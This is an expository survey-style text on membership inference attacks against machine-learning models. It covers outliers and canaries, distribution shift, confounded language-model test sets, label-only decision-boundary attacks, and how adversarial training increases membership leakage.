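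Not every attack benefits from outliers. Wang and colleagues planted 300 mislabelled images among 15,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ran each attack six times, at a false positive rate of 10%. The likelihood-ratio attack found nearly all of them, as did a simpler attack that subtracts a shadow model's loss on the record from the target model's loss. Of the planted images that either attack found, 97% were found by both. But the attack of Shokri and colleagues did worse on the planted images than on ordinary members, and so did an attack that uses only the predicted labels of shifted copies. Wang and colleagues put this down to the attack models' training data, which contained no such extreme cases. An outlier in the training set is easy to identify for an attacker who knows how a model would treat it without having trained on it, but an attacker who has only learned what a typical member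 looks like may mistake it for a non-member.

Auditors call planted records of this kind canaries and use them to estimate how much a training method can leak in a bad case. If the canaries are too strange, the estimate may be of little use for judging the risk to real people's data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) points out that some canaries for language models contain tokens that could never occur in real user data, and it constructs more plausible ones.

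These results support the weaker version of the common-cause premise, that rare records leak the most, at least under attacks that evaluate each record separately. They do not show that rare records are more likely to be members. If a patient's record is very unusual, an attacker can easily tell whether or not the hospital trained on it.

### A model queried on another population

A hospital may train a model on its own patients' data and share the model with hospitals elsewhere. Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020) extended the membership game to this case in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*. Members still come from the training distribution P, but non-members may come from another distribution P*.

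Their analysis starts from the attack on losses bounded by B, whose advantage in the standard game is the generalization gap divided by B. With non-members from P*, it becomes

advantage = (average loss on P* − average loss on the training set) / B

Adding and subtracting the average loss on fresh records from P splits this into two parts:

advantage = (loss on P* − loss on P) / B + (loss on P − loss on the training set) / B

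The first part measures how much worse the model does on the other population, regardless of who was in its training set. The second is the standard advantage. Suppose B is 1 and a model's average loss is 0.10 on its training records, 0.12 on other patients at the same hospital and 0.40 on patients elsewhere. The advantage is then 0.30, of which 0.28 comes from the difference between hospitals. The attack would label the hospital's other patients as members almost as often as it labeled actual members.

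Tople and colleagues propose to shrink the first part with causal models, which predict a label only from its direct causes. An ordinary, "associational" model may use any feature that correlates with the label, and these correlations can change between populations. Tople and colleagues prove that the attacker's worst-case advantage over all P* is no higher for a causal model than for an associational one. With unlimited training data, the advantage against the causal model falls to zero.

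The proof needs strong assumptions. The developer must know and observe all the direct causes, and their relation to the label must be the same in both populations. Any record that can occur in the new population must also be possible in the old one. To cover attackers in general, and not only the one that uses bounded losses, the proof also requires a strongly convex loss, a condition that deep networks do not meet. The theorem compares worst cases, so it does not show that the causal model leaks less for any particular pair of hospitals.

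Their experiments used simulated data with known causes. They trained a neural network on all the features and a causal model on only the label's direct causes, then ran membership inference attacks on both. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. To create the shifted population, they changed every probability except that of the label given its causes. On one benchmark, where the models predicted the report on an X-ray, attacks on the neural network reached 80% accuracy on the shifted data. Attacks on the causal model stayed below 60% and fell to 50% with more than 100,000 records.

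Partial causal knowledge gave less protection against the attack. On another benchmark, the attack was right 50% of the time against a model that used the two true causes, 52% when the model also used one non-causal feature, and 61% when it used two. The attack was right 76% of the time against the neural network.

Another test used handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the correct label in training but the wrong one in testing. An ordinary network was 87% accurate on the training digits and 16% accurate on the test digits, and the membership inference attack on it was 66% accurate. A network trained to rely on features that predict the label equally well in every training environment was 70% accurate on the training digits and 69% accurate on the test digits, and the attack on it was 53% accurate.

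The effect of training set size suggests that attacks recognize a record's population when non-members come from the shifted distribution. With non-members from the training distribution, the accuracy of attacks on the X-ray network fell to 50% once it had trained on about 10,000 records. With non-members from the shifted distribution, accuracy rose as the training set grew. More training data normally makes each record harder to identify, but it would make populations easier to tell apart, since the more thoroughly a network learns its own population, the more differently it treats another.

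Generalization and privacy were also less closely linked than the theory might suggest. In *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) compared several training methods designed to generalize to new populations. They trained on digits and pictures of clothing rotated by 15 to 75 degrees, and tested on rotations of 0 and 90 degrees. Methods with higher accuracy on the new angles usually leaked less. But one method, which pushes together the representations of randomly paired images of the same class, was easier to attack than the method used for the coloured digits, even though it generalized better.

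Such exceptions are possible because accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the correct label first. The wide-margin classifier described earlier always predicted the correct label, but an attacker could still identify its training examples from its confidence scores.

Leakage more closely tracked how well a model had learned stable features, which have the same relation to the label in every population, such as the shape of a digit. To measure this, Mahajan and colleagues checked how near to each other the model placed rotated copies of the same image, compared with other images. The methods that placed copies closest together were consistently the hardest to attack. This measurement was impossible on chest X-rays from three hospital collections, which had no known matching pairs. On the X-rays, too, one method had a larger generalization gap than another but about the same leakage.

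This correlation is weaker evidence about membership than it seems, because the members all came from the training angles and the non-members from the test angles. An attack could succeed just by distinguishing images rotated by 45 degrees from images rotated by 90. That attack would fail against a rotation-invariant model, whether or not the model had memorized individual images.

### When the source itself is the secret

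*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) argues that games are more realistic when members and non-members come from different populations. Real training sets tend to come from one hospital, region or school, and non-members often come from elsewhere. In the paper's game, the challenger picks one of several sources at random, trains the model on records from it, and draws non-members from the other sources. The attacker does not know which source the challenger picked and, without the model, can do no better than guess. Any success beyond guessing therefore reflects a leak from the model.

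Differential privacy offers little protection in this game. Humphries and colleagues prove that when all records come from one distribution, the membership advantage is at most (e^κ − 1 + 2τ)/(e^κ + 1), or about 0.46 for a privacy budget κ of 1 and a negligible τ. But differential privacy limits the influence of a single record, and in this game a different source changes all n records together. In the extreme case where every record from a source is identical, the only available bound on the likelihood ratio is e^(nκ), which is too large to be useful for any realistic n.

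Researchers tested existing attacks on census, court and medical data. For each split of members and non-members by source, they also mixed the two groups and divided them again at random, to recreate the standard membership inference game. In all their experiments with dependent data, attacks did significantly better on the original split. When a clustering algorithm had separated members from non-members, attacks could be perfect even against privately trained models.

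Revealing which source supplied the training data can be a serious breach, for instance if the source is a clinic for one disease. But it is closer to what security researchers call property inference, which is learning something about the training set as a whole. In this game, the non-members never come from the source that trained the model, so the attacker can label everyone from that source a member without any false positives. The standard game is the relevant test when an attacker wants to know whether one resident of a region was a patient at its hospital, because the attacker has to distinguish that person from the neighbours.

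### Tests that an attacker can pass without the model

In Humphries and colleagues' game, an attacker who ignores the model can do no better than chance. Many tests on large language models lacked even this property. Developers often do not disclose which texts they trained on and rarely set aside a random sample for comparison, so researchers assembled members and non-members afterwards. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

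Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that this makes the task easy even for "blind" attacks, which never query a model. One such attack extracts the dates mentioned in a text and labels it a member if all of them are before 2023. On WikiMIA, this attack found 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published attack found 43.2%. A classifier that uses only word counts found 94.7%. Blind attacks beat the best published results on all eight test sets examined, five of which appear below.

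| Test set | False positive rate | Members found by the best published attack | Members found by a blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

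Differences between the sources of members and non-members can be hard to remove. When the members were papers from all earlier months, looking for papers that cite nothing from 2022 or later was enough to identify them. Even with a gap of one month, the vocabulary had changed, and papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term for a conference whose deadline fell that month. LAION-MI uses captions selected to be hard to tell apart on average, but a few unusual characters still identified some members.

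Das and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot show whether the models leak membership information. The published attacks may still have extracted some.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in the language of medical trials. Including a record in the training set is the treatment, and the attack's score for that record is the outcome. Memorization is the causal effect of the treatment, meaning the difference between the record's score when the model trained on it and the score it would otherwise have got. Retraining with and without randomly chosen records amounts to a randomized trial, whereas comparing old Wikipedia pages with new ones is an observational study in which the date affects both the treatment and the outcome. In the observational study, the observed difference in scores is the effect of training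 plus the difference that would have existed anyway.

Statisticians can sometimes remove the second part by comparing only similar documents, or by giving more weight to non-members that resemble members. For this purpose, Even and colleagues derive estimators and test them on language models, among others. The correction requires comparable members and non-members, which are hard to find when a cutoff date alone separates the two groups.

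Two other proposals estimate what the scores would have been if the model had not trained on the data being tested. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) learns how non-members' scores depend on their content, and uses this to predict the scores of non-members that resemble the training data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models pretrained on many tables of data, and repeats the test on a second model that trained on different data. Any accuracy the attack achieves on the second model must come from differences between the sources, so only the additional accuracy on the first model counts as evidence of membership.

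### Language models after matching

The remaining option is to match members and non-members before the test. *OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published all the training data. It covered nine kinds of text, including web pages, code, research papers and mathematics problems, and built the test set as follows.

1. Take candidate non-members from the same source as the training texts, such as held-out data or documents that the developers rejected.
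2. Discard any candidate if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences also occur in the training data. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Among the texts that remained, the average overlap was 5.3%.
3. Where the developers had filtered by quality, use non-members just below the quality threshold and members just above it.
4. Search for a set of members with nearly the same word frequencies as the non-members, the same number of texts, about the same total length and, where dates are known, similar dates.

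As a check, they trained a blind word-counting classifier on the result. Its AUC was 0.50 on average and between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text, so word frequencies no longer revealed membership.

They then ran 18 attacks on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was only 0.68, which two attacks reached. One of these is among the simplest and compares the model's loss on a text with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The 15 attacks that do not learn from labelled examples averaged 0.58. The best published AUC on WikiMIA had been 0.84, but that figure comes from different models and texts, so the drop to 0.68 does not measure exactly how much of the earlier success was due to the confound.

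Shi and colleagues also made a second version of the test set, with the same non-members but with members drawn at random, without matching quality, dates or wording. The resulting mismatch between members and non-members changed the AUC of individual attacks by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, it raised the AUC of an attack that uses only the model's loss by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression attack by 0.31. A difference in source can therefore hide leakage as well as falsely suggest it, because an attack can mistake non-members for members if they are texts that any model predicts well.

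The matched test also found strong leakage on three collections of mathematics problems written or selected for training, where the eight better attacks had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Repetition doesn't explain this, since web pages that appeared nine times in the training data were harder to detect than problems that appeared once or twice. Perhaps such problems stand out from the rest of a model's training data, as the planted images did in CIFAR-10, but Shi and colleagues did not test this. The blind classifier could barely tell members from non-members in these collections (its AUC was at most 0.52), so the attacks must have relied on the model's response, unless the two groups differed in something that word counts miss.

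## Distance to the decision boundary as evidence of membership

The most direct link between the two attacks is that finding an adversarial example can be a step in membership inference. The attacker searches for the smallest change to a record that makes the model mislabel it. If even that change is large, the attacker treats it as evidence that the model trained on the record. The hypothesis is that training pushes the decision boundary away from the records the model trains on.

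### Measuring distance from labels alone

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, developed the idea for models that return a label but no confidence. With a single query to such a model, an attacker can only call misclassified records non-members and all others members. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the accuracy of this "gap attack" is

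1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

If a model has 100% accuracy on training records and 80% on fresh ones, the gap attack is 60% accurate. To do better, the attacker must distinguish members from non-members among the records the model labels correctly.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues' reason for using distance comes from logistic regression, where distance and confidence carry the same information. If the model's confidence is p and its weight vector is w, the Euclidean distance to the boundary is

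ln(p/(1 − p)) / ‖w‖

In the two-input model, for example, a confidence of 0.82 corresponds to the distance of 0.67 calculated earlier. All records share the same ‖w‖, so ranking them by distance or by confidence gives the same order. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected this to hold roughly for deep networks too, because they are close to linear near the data.

The attack runs as follows.

1. Submit the record. If the model mislabels it, set the distance to zero.
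2. Otherwise, find a random input to which the model gives a different label.
3. Search along the line from that input to the record until reaching the decision boundary.
4. Query points around the boundary point, and use their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces.
5. Take a step in the estimated direction and search back towards the record, which usually gives a closer boundary point. Repeat the last two steps until the query budget runs out.
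6. Call the record a member if its distance to the closest mislabelled point exceeds a threshold.

Steps 2 to 5 are an existing adversarial attack called HopSkipJump, which needs only labels. A faster version skips the search, adds random noise to many copies of the record, and counts how many the model still labels correctly. For a linear model, this count also depends only on the distance to the boundary. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, about 91% of the copies of the two-input record would keep their label.

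Choquette-Choo and colleagues set the threshold with a shadow model. Li and Zhang (2020) independently developed much the same attack in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, but assumed an attacker with no data at all. Their attacker generates 100 images of random pixels, which are certainly non-members, measures their distances to the decision boundary, and picks a threshold within the range of those distances. Almost any choice in the middle of the range worked well. The random images are far from any natural image, but the attacker uses them only to set the threshold.

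### Results of the label-only attacks

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared the attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. The last column of the table gives the boundary attack's accuracy for the two image sets and the random-noise attack's accuracy for the others.

| Data | Gap attack | Confidence attack | Robustness to changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
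| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records (Adult) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Attacks that used only labels worked nearly as well as those that used confidence scores, but the contribution of measuring robustness varied widely. On CIFAR-100, the gap attack's 83.5% accuracy implies that the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, so most of the attack's success came from checking whether the model misclassified an image. Measuring distance added 4.5 points. Random changes added 20 points on the purchase records and nothing on the census records.

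The attack needs many queries. On CIFAR-10, it matched the confidence attack with about 2,500 queries per image, which cost roughly 25 cents per image at one commercial service's prices. With fewer than 300 queries, random noise worked better than the boundary search.

Hiding or distorting the confidences does not stop these attacks. MemGuard is a defence that alters the reported confidences but never the label. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests, it reduced the confidence attack to guessing but did not affect the label-only attacks. Li and Zhang found the same on CIFAR-10, where MemGuard lowered the AUC of a confidence attack from 0.87 to 0.52 but left the boundary attack's AUC at 0.87.

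Li and Zhang also measured distance to the boundary, meaning the change needed to flip the label. For their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, it averaged 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. Misclassified non-members may account for some of this difference, because such attacks usually count their distance as zero. As a check, they computed certified radii, which are distances within which the label provably stays the same. Across four datasets, the average radius was larger for members in 23 of 24 comparisons and larger for non-members in the other, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1036 for members against 0.1032 for non-members.

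Another label-only attack replaces adversarial changes with ordinary ones, such as shifting the image by a few pixels. Developers often train on shifted copies to reduce overfitting, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that this can make membership easier to infer. When they trained on copies shifted by up to five pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%. The confidence and boundary attacks became weaker, but the attack using shifted copies became stronger because the model had learned to recognize those copies too.

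### Attacks with access to the parameters

An attacker who has the model's parameters can use gradients instead of labels to search for an adversarial example. In *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage*, Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues (2022) used a variant of projected gradient descent that allowed changes as large as the whole range of pixel values. They measured the size of the change that produced a confidently wrong prediction, which can be much larger than the distance to the decision boundary.

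On four publicly available CIFAR-100 networks, this attack required no training data and had an AUC between 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for an attack based on the loss. Attackers who already knew some of the members could do better on some networks. By training an attack model on the outputs of the network's last two layers, they reached an AUC of 0.97 on one network and 0.99 on another.

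Some of the success again came from the model's mistakes. Del Grosso and colleagues note that the true positive rate jumps suddenly as the threshold rises above zero, because the model misclassifies many images from the start and most of those are non-members.

In *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues, 2022), the measurement is how the confidence changes on the way to the adversarial example. Their hypothesis is that a trained classifier has local peaks of confidence around its training records. They draw a straight line from the record x to its adversarial example x + δ, divide it into N equal steps, and add up the changes in the model's highest confidence γ:

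Σ |γ(x + (k/N)δ) − γ(x + ((k − 1)/N)δ)|, for k = 1 to N

A larger sum counts as evidence of membership. On a CIFAR-10 network, the new score had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the distance attack of Del Grosso and colleagues, and both are close to guessing. The new score may also be more similar to older ones than it seems. In a model with two labels, the highest confidence at the boundary is 0.5, so if confidence falls steadily along the line, the sum equals the record's confidence minus 0.5. With more labels or an uneven path, the sum can contain more information.

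The 0.54 is far below the 0.78 that Del Grosso and colleagues reported for a different CIFAR-10 network. Jalalzai and colleagues also used a different search algorithm, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. Measuring the distance to the boundary more accurately therefore did not make the membership inference attack stronger, though the different networks prevent a clean comparison.

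Preprocessing may also explain the high figures. Jalalzai and colleagues reused the earlier experimental set-up, in which the attacked training images had the kind of padding that developers add to vary their training data. They then removed the padding and concluded that such preprocessing may favour membership attacks, especially attacks that make large changes to the image. If the non-members had no padding, an attack could have succeeded partly by detecting it, much as the blind attacks on language-model test sets detected dates.

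### Counting steps and designing queries

The number of steps an adversarial search takes can also serve as a membership score. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, run an ordinary adversarial attack on the record, count the iterations until it succeeds, and call the record a member if the count is high. The attack can be HopSkipJump if the model returns only labels, random changes that lower the true label's confidence if it returns confidences, or projected gradient descent if the attacker has the parameters.

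When only labels were available, the count was about as informative as the distance. Their AUCs were within 0.01 of each other in nine of twelve comparisons across four network types and three image datasets, and the count's largest advantage was 0.69 against 0.67. With access to the parameters, the count did much better on one CIFAR-100 network, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.88 for the distance and 0.89 for the loss. On most other networks, its lead over the better of those two was small or absent.

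The similarity is expected because projected gradient descent takes steps of a fixed size. Xue and colleagues used steps of 0.001 and a budget of 3/255, so an attack that moved steadily in one direction would reach the edge of the budget in about 12 steps. The step count is therefore a coarse measure of distance that also partly reflects how much the attack changed direction.

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider the count more practical than shadow models. A label-only search took about four seconds per image, while training one shadow model took at least half an hour. For this reason, they compared their method only with attacks that need no shadow models, so its performance relative to the likelihood-ratio attack is unknown. The conference version of their paper corrects a sentence in the preprint that said members were closer to the boundary. The method relies on members being farther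 away.

All these attacks alter the input to measure something about the original record. An attacker can also design the altered input to reveal membership directly. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind, Wen and colleagues' *Canary in a Coalmine*, which generates several adversarially optimized queries around a candidate record and combines the model's responses.

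With F(S, x) as the output for input x of a model trained on S, an ideal query of this type would maximize the effect of the record z on the output at a nearby point:

maximize |F(S, x + δ) − F(S without z, x + δ)| over small δ

An ordinary adversarial attacker searches for an input that maximizes the loss of one fixed model. A membership inference attacker can use the same gradient methods to search for an input on which models trained with and without a patient's record disagree most. The two searches can lead to different inputs. For example, the models may disagree most about an altered record that both still label correctly, and that record would be useless as an adversarial example.

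LeakBoost goes further and starts from random noise. It needs the model's parameters and works in three stages.

1. Record the activations, the numbers that the network computes in its inner layers, when it processes the candidate image.
2. Adjust the pixels of the noise image step by step so that it produces similar activations.
3. Run an existing membership test on the resulting image instead of the candidate. The test that worked best compares the gradient of the loss with the gradients expected for members and non-members.

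Kravchik Taub and colleagues report that this raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found more than ten times as many members as strong earlier attacks. Leakage was greatest when the optimization took few, small steps, so the queries probably still looked much like noise.

LeakBoost is therefore a membership attack that queries the model with off-surface images, which fits the common-cause argument. But the image being tested for membership is still an ordinary one, and the attack searches the network's response for traces of that image, not for a wrong label.

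### Attacks on correctly classified images

*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, by Rezaei and Liu (2021), challenges the claim that distance reveals membership. They gave the attacker the model's parameters, unlimited queries and the true membership of up to 80% of the data. They tested nine image classifiers and, unlike most earlier researchers, reported results separately for images the model labelled correctly.

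On images that the model classified correctly, an attack using boundary distance was right between 49% and 53% of the time. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average distance was 51.3 for members and 50.3 for non-members, with a standard deviation of about 15 in each group. Rezaei and Liu concluded that models behave much the same on training and fresh images when they classify both correctly.

The usual metrics can make an attack look accurate even when it produces many false positives. One attack on a CIFAR-100 network had 87% precision and identified 98% of members, but it also flagged 65% of non-members. Its precision was high only because the test contained five members for every non-member. For an attack on another CIFAR-100 network, reversing that ratio lowered precision from 87% to 21%.

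Del Grosso and colleagues disputed the conclusion, reporting that they had repeated some of the experiments and got different results. The results might differ because their figures include misclassified images, or because they used a different search for adversarial examples. Rezaei and Liu had conceded that their estimate of the distance was approximate and that a more accurate one might reveal more.

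In *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, Xu and Tan (2023) ran the label-only boundary attack on six models, first on a mixture of correctly and incorrectly classified images, then only on correctly classified ones. The AUC fell from 0.70–0.83 to 0.63–0.73. Distance thus carries some information beyond the model's mistakes, but earlier results overstated how much. All six models had large gaps between training and test accuracy, from 18 to 42 percentage points, so the attack would probably be weaker against well-trained models.

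Rezaei and Liu also tested an attack that used the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss changes as the image changes. On correctly labelled images, this attack on a CIFAR-100 network was right 70% of the time with 6% false positives, while distance to the decision boundary did no better than guessing on the same network. Input sensitivity can therefore reveal membership, but it may mostly reflect the network's confidence. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p as the confidence p approaches 1. The network's average confidence on these images was 99.96% for members and 94.67% for non-members.

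### Correcting for easy examples

Even if distance were measured exactly, a threshold on it would conflate membership with difficulty, just as a single confidence threshold does. For the two records used earlier to illustrate the likelihood-ratio attack, scores of 1.5 and 3.0 correspond to distances of 0.67 and 1.34 if the deployed model has weights 2 and −1. A distance threshold would be more likely to label the second record a member, although training on it barely changes its score.

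The poor results at low false positive rates are consistent with this. In Xu and Tan's tests on correctly classified images, attacks using plain distance identified at most 0.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *OSLO* (2024) also notes that existing label-only attacks identify few members when false positives must be rare.

The likelihood-ratio attack corrects for difficulty by training shadow models with and without each record. Xu and Tan wanted a correction that needs only labels. They shift the image slightly up, down, left and right, measure the distance for each copy, and subtract the average:

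relative distance = distance of the record − average distance of its shifted copies

The copies' average distance approximates how far the record would be from the boundary if the model had not trained on it. Suppose a member has a distance of 1.2 and its copies average 0.9, while an easy non-member has a distance of 2.0 and its copies average 1.95. A threshold on plain distance would pick the non-member. Subtracting the copies' average gives relative distances of 0.3 for the member and 0.05 for the non-member, so a threshold on relative distance would correctly pick the member.

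Xu and Tan also found that the measured distances were unreliable. HopSkipJump starts from a random mislabelled image, and that image's class affects where the search ends. In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary search came within 10% of the shortest known distance for only 107. Their improved search starts from one image of each of the other classes and gradually drops the classes where progress is slow. It came within 10% for 199 of the 200 images.

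The table shows how much each change contributed on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images.

| Membership score | AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, ordinary search | 0.629 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Distance, improved search | 0.638 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Relative distance, ordinary search | 0.665 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Relative distance, improved search | 0.715 | 1.4% | 4.0% |

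Improving the search alone hardly helps, so inaccurate distances were not the main weakness. Correcting for difficulty helps more, and doing both helps most. However, the figures at low false positive rates come from a test of only 1,000 images. If half of them were members, 1.4% is only seven images.

The method also depends on how the model was trained, because Xu and Tan assume that the shifted copies behave like non-members. If the developer trained on shifted copies, as many do, the model may be about as robust on the copies as on the original, and subtracting the copies' distances would remove part of the membership signal. Choquette-Choo and colleagues' results with shifted training images suggest this is a real risk.

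### Members are harder to attack

These experiments give some support to the hypothesis that training moves the decision boundary away from members, at least in overfitted models. This connects training-set sensitivity to input sensitivity in practice, although the two invented classifiers showed that they are logically independent. The connection does not imply that the same weakness enables both attacks.

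The boundary attack classifies a record as a member when an adversarial example is hard to find, and as a non-member when a tiny change is enough. If a model were trained on a hospital's patient records, those patients would be easier to identify because the model is more robust on their records than on other people's. The attack therefore relies on the opposite of what a single shared weakness would predict, which is that the records most exposed to one attack should tend to be the most exposed to the other.

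Overfitting could be a common cause of both effects. A model that moves its boundary away from its training records may move it closer to fresh ones, making members identifiable and fresh inputs vulnerable. This could explain why the two groups differ, but members have adversarial examples too. In Li and Zhang's most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the average change needed to mislabel a member was 1.08 in L2 distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over an image's 3,072 values moves each by about 5/255, which is less than the customary budget of 8/255 and which a person would hardly notice.

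The two attacks also respond differently to more training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that all their membership attacks became steadily weaker as the training set grew and the generalization gap shrank. But Stutz and colleagues found that more training images barely protected their classifiers against ordinary adversarial attacks. Anyone who proposes a shared cause would have to explain this difference.

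A record's distance to the decision boundary depends on several things, including how difficult the record is to classify, how the model was trained and whether the record was in the training set. An attacker inferring membership tries to isolate the effect of the last factor, which is why subtracting the distances of similar inputs improves the attack. An attacker looking for an adversarial example has no reason to subtract anything, because an input close to the boundary is vulnerable regardless of why it is close.

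## What adversarial training does to membership leakage

Adversarial training is a good test of whether both attacks exploit the same weakness, because it directly reduces the sensitivity that adversarial examples exploit. If they do, an adversarially trained model should leak less about its members than an ordinary one. The boundary attacks suggest that it would leak more, since they identify members by the model's greater robustness on them, and adversarial training increases robustness at exactly those records.

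Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training records. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause:

minimize the average, over training records (x, y), of max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximization is the search for an adversarial example, and training repeats this search as the parameters change. The average covers only the training records, so the model may be less robust on new ones.

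### Six defences, three datasets, three attacks

Song and colleagues tested six defences. Three estimate the worst-case loss by attacking the model during training. Mądry and colleagues' method trains only on images altered by projected gradient descent. Distributional adversarial training replaces the fixed limit on changes to the image with a penalty on larger changes. Difference-based adversarial training, or TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty when the model's outputs for the original and altered images differ.

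The other three defences are verifiable. They compute an upper bound on the loss within the budget, so if the model is still correct in this worst case, no adversarial example exists within that budget. Interval bound propagation, for example, tracks the range of values that each activation in the network can take as the pixels vary. The other two use duality and abstract interpretation.

The datasets were Yale Face (1,900 photographs of 38 people), Fashion-MNIST (60,000 greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. All three membership attacks apply a threshold to the model's confidence in the true label. The first measures that confidence on the unaltered record, the second measures it on an adversarial example made from the record, and the third uses the lowest confidence that the verification method cannot rule out. Song and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy,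 so their results apply to a well-informed attacker.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in percent.

| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images | Membership attack, unaltered images | Membership attack, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 57.43 | 50.86 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.3 | 96.1 | 46.6 | 74.89 | 75.67 |
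| Distributional | 90.1 | 40.6 | 25.9 | 67.16 | 64.24 |
| Difference-based | 88.0 | 76.1 | 46.5 | 61.18 | 67.08 |

Using the better attack on each model, membership advantage rose from 14.86% for the ordinary model to 51.34% for the model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. On Fashion-MNIST, the same method raised it from 14.24% to 28.98%. The largest increase was on Yale Face, where interval bound propagation raised it from 11.70% to 52.10%. Adversarial training also raised the advantage outside image classification, from 10.72% to 20.26% on smartphone motion data.

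However, two methods that were equally robust on CIFAR-10 test images leaked different amounts of membership information. The membership advantage was 51% for Mądry and colleagues' method and 34% for the difference-based method. Their robustness differed more on the training images, where Mądry and colleagues' method was correct under attack 96% of the time and the difference-based method 76%.

### Robustness that does not generalize

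That difference is central to Song and colleagues' explanation. Adversarial training makes predictions stable around each training image, but this stability only partly carries over to new images. Their most exposed CIFAR-10 model withstood attacks on 96% of training images but only 47% of test images. An attacker who guessed that an image was a training member whenever the model still labelled its altered version correctly would be right about 74.7% of the time, almost as often as with the best confidence threshold.

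On unaltered images, mistakes explain much less of the leakage. The same model was 100% accurate on training images and 87% accurate on test images, so an attack that relied on mistakes alone would be right only 56% of the time. The confidence-threshold attack was right 75% of the time, so adversarial training had also made the model much more confident about members than about non-members it classified correctly.

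The results on altered images are hard to reconcile with a single shared weakness. If over-sensitivity to small changes revealed members, altering the images should have helped the membership inference attack most against the ordinary model, which reacts to such changes most. Instead, it reduced the attack's accuracy on that model from 57.43% to 50.86%, and the membership advantage fell from about 15% to under 2%. A budget of 8/255 pushes practically every image, member or non-member, across the ordinary model's decision boundary, which hides the difference between the two groups. For the adversarially trained model, altering the images raised the attack's accuracy slightly, from 74.89% to 75.67%, because most members withstood the change and about half of the non-members did not. The gain was larger on Yale Face, from 61.69% to 68.83%.

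Querying a model with adversarially altered images helps a membership attack only if the model is robust on most of its training images, as the results for the distributional defence show. The model trained with this defence was not robust on about 60% of its CIFAR-10 training images, and altering the images weakened the attack, as it did for the ordinary model.

More elaborate queries revealed somewhat more about membership. Song and colleagues made nine altered versions of each CIFAR-10 image, one aimed at each wrong label, and trained attack models on the target model's outputs for them. On the model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, this beat their other attacks for every class, with accuracy ranging from 69% to 91% across classes. They suggest that the nine versions contain information about the distance to every neighbouring class, whereas an untargeted attack reflects only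 one nearby boundary. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact perturbation budget used in training. On Yale Face, the attack worked best with budgets of 9/255 and 10/255, slightly above the training budget of 8/255.

To check whether the defence had made the model more sensitive to its training set S, Song and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class, retrained the model, and measured how much its confidence in the removed images changed. They did this six times, for 60 images in all. Removing images changed the adversarially trained model's confidence more than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the defence made the output more sensitive to S even though it made it less sensitive to the input x. With only one retraining per group, some of the change could be due to the randomness of training, but the result is consistent with those of the attacks.

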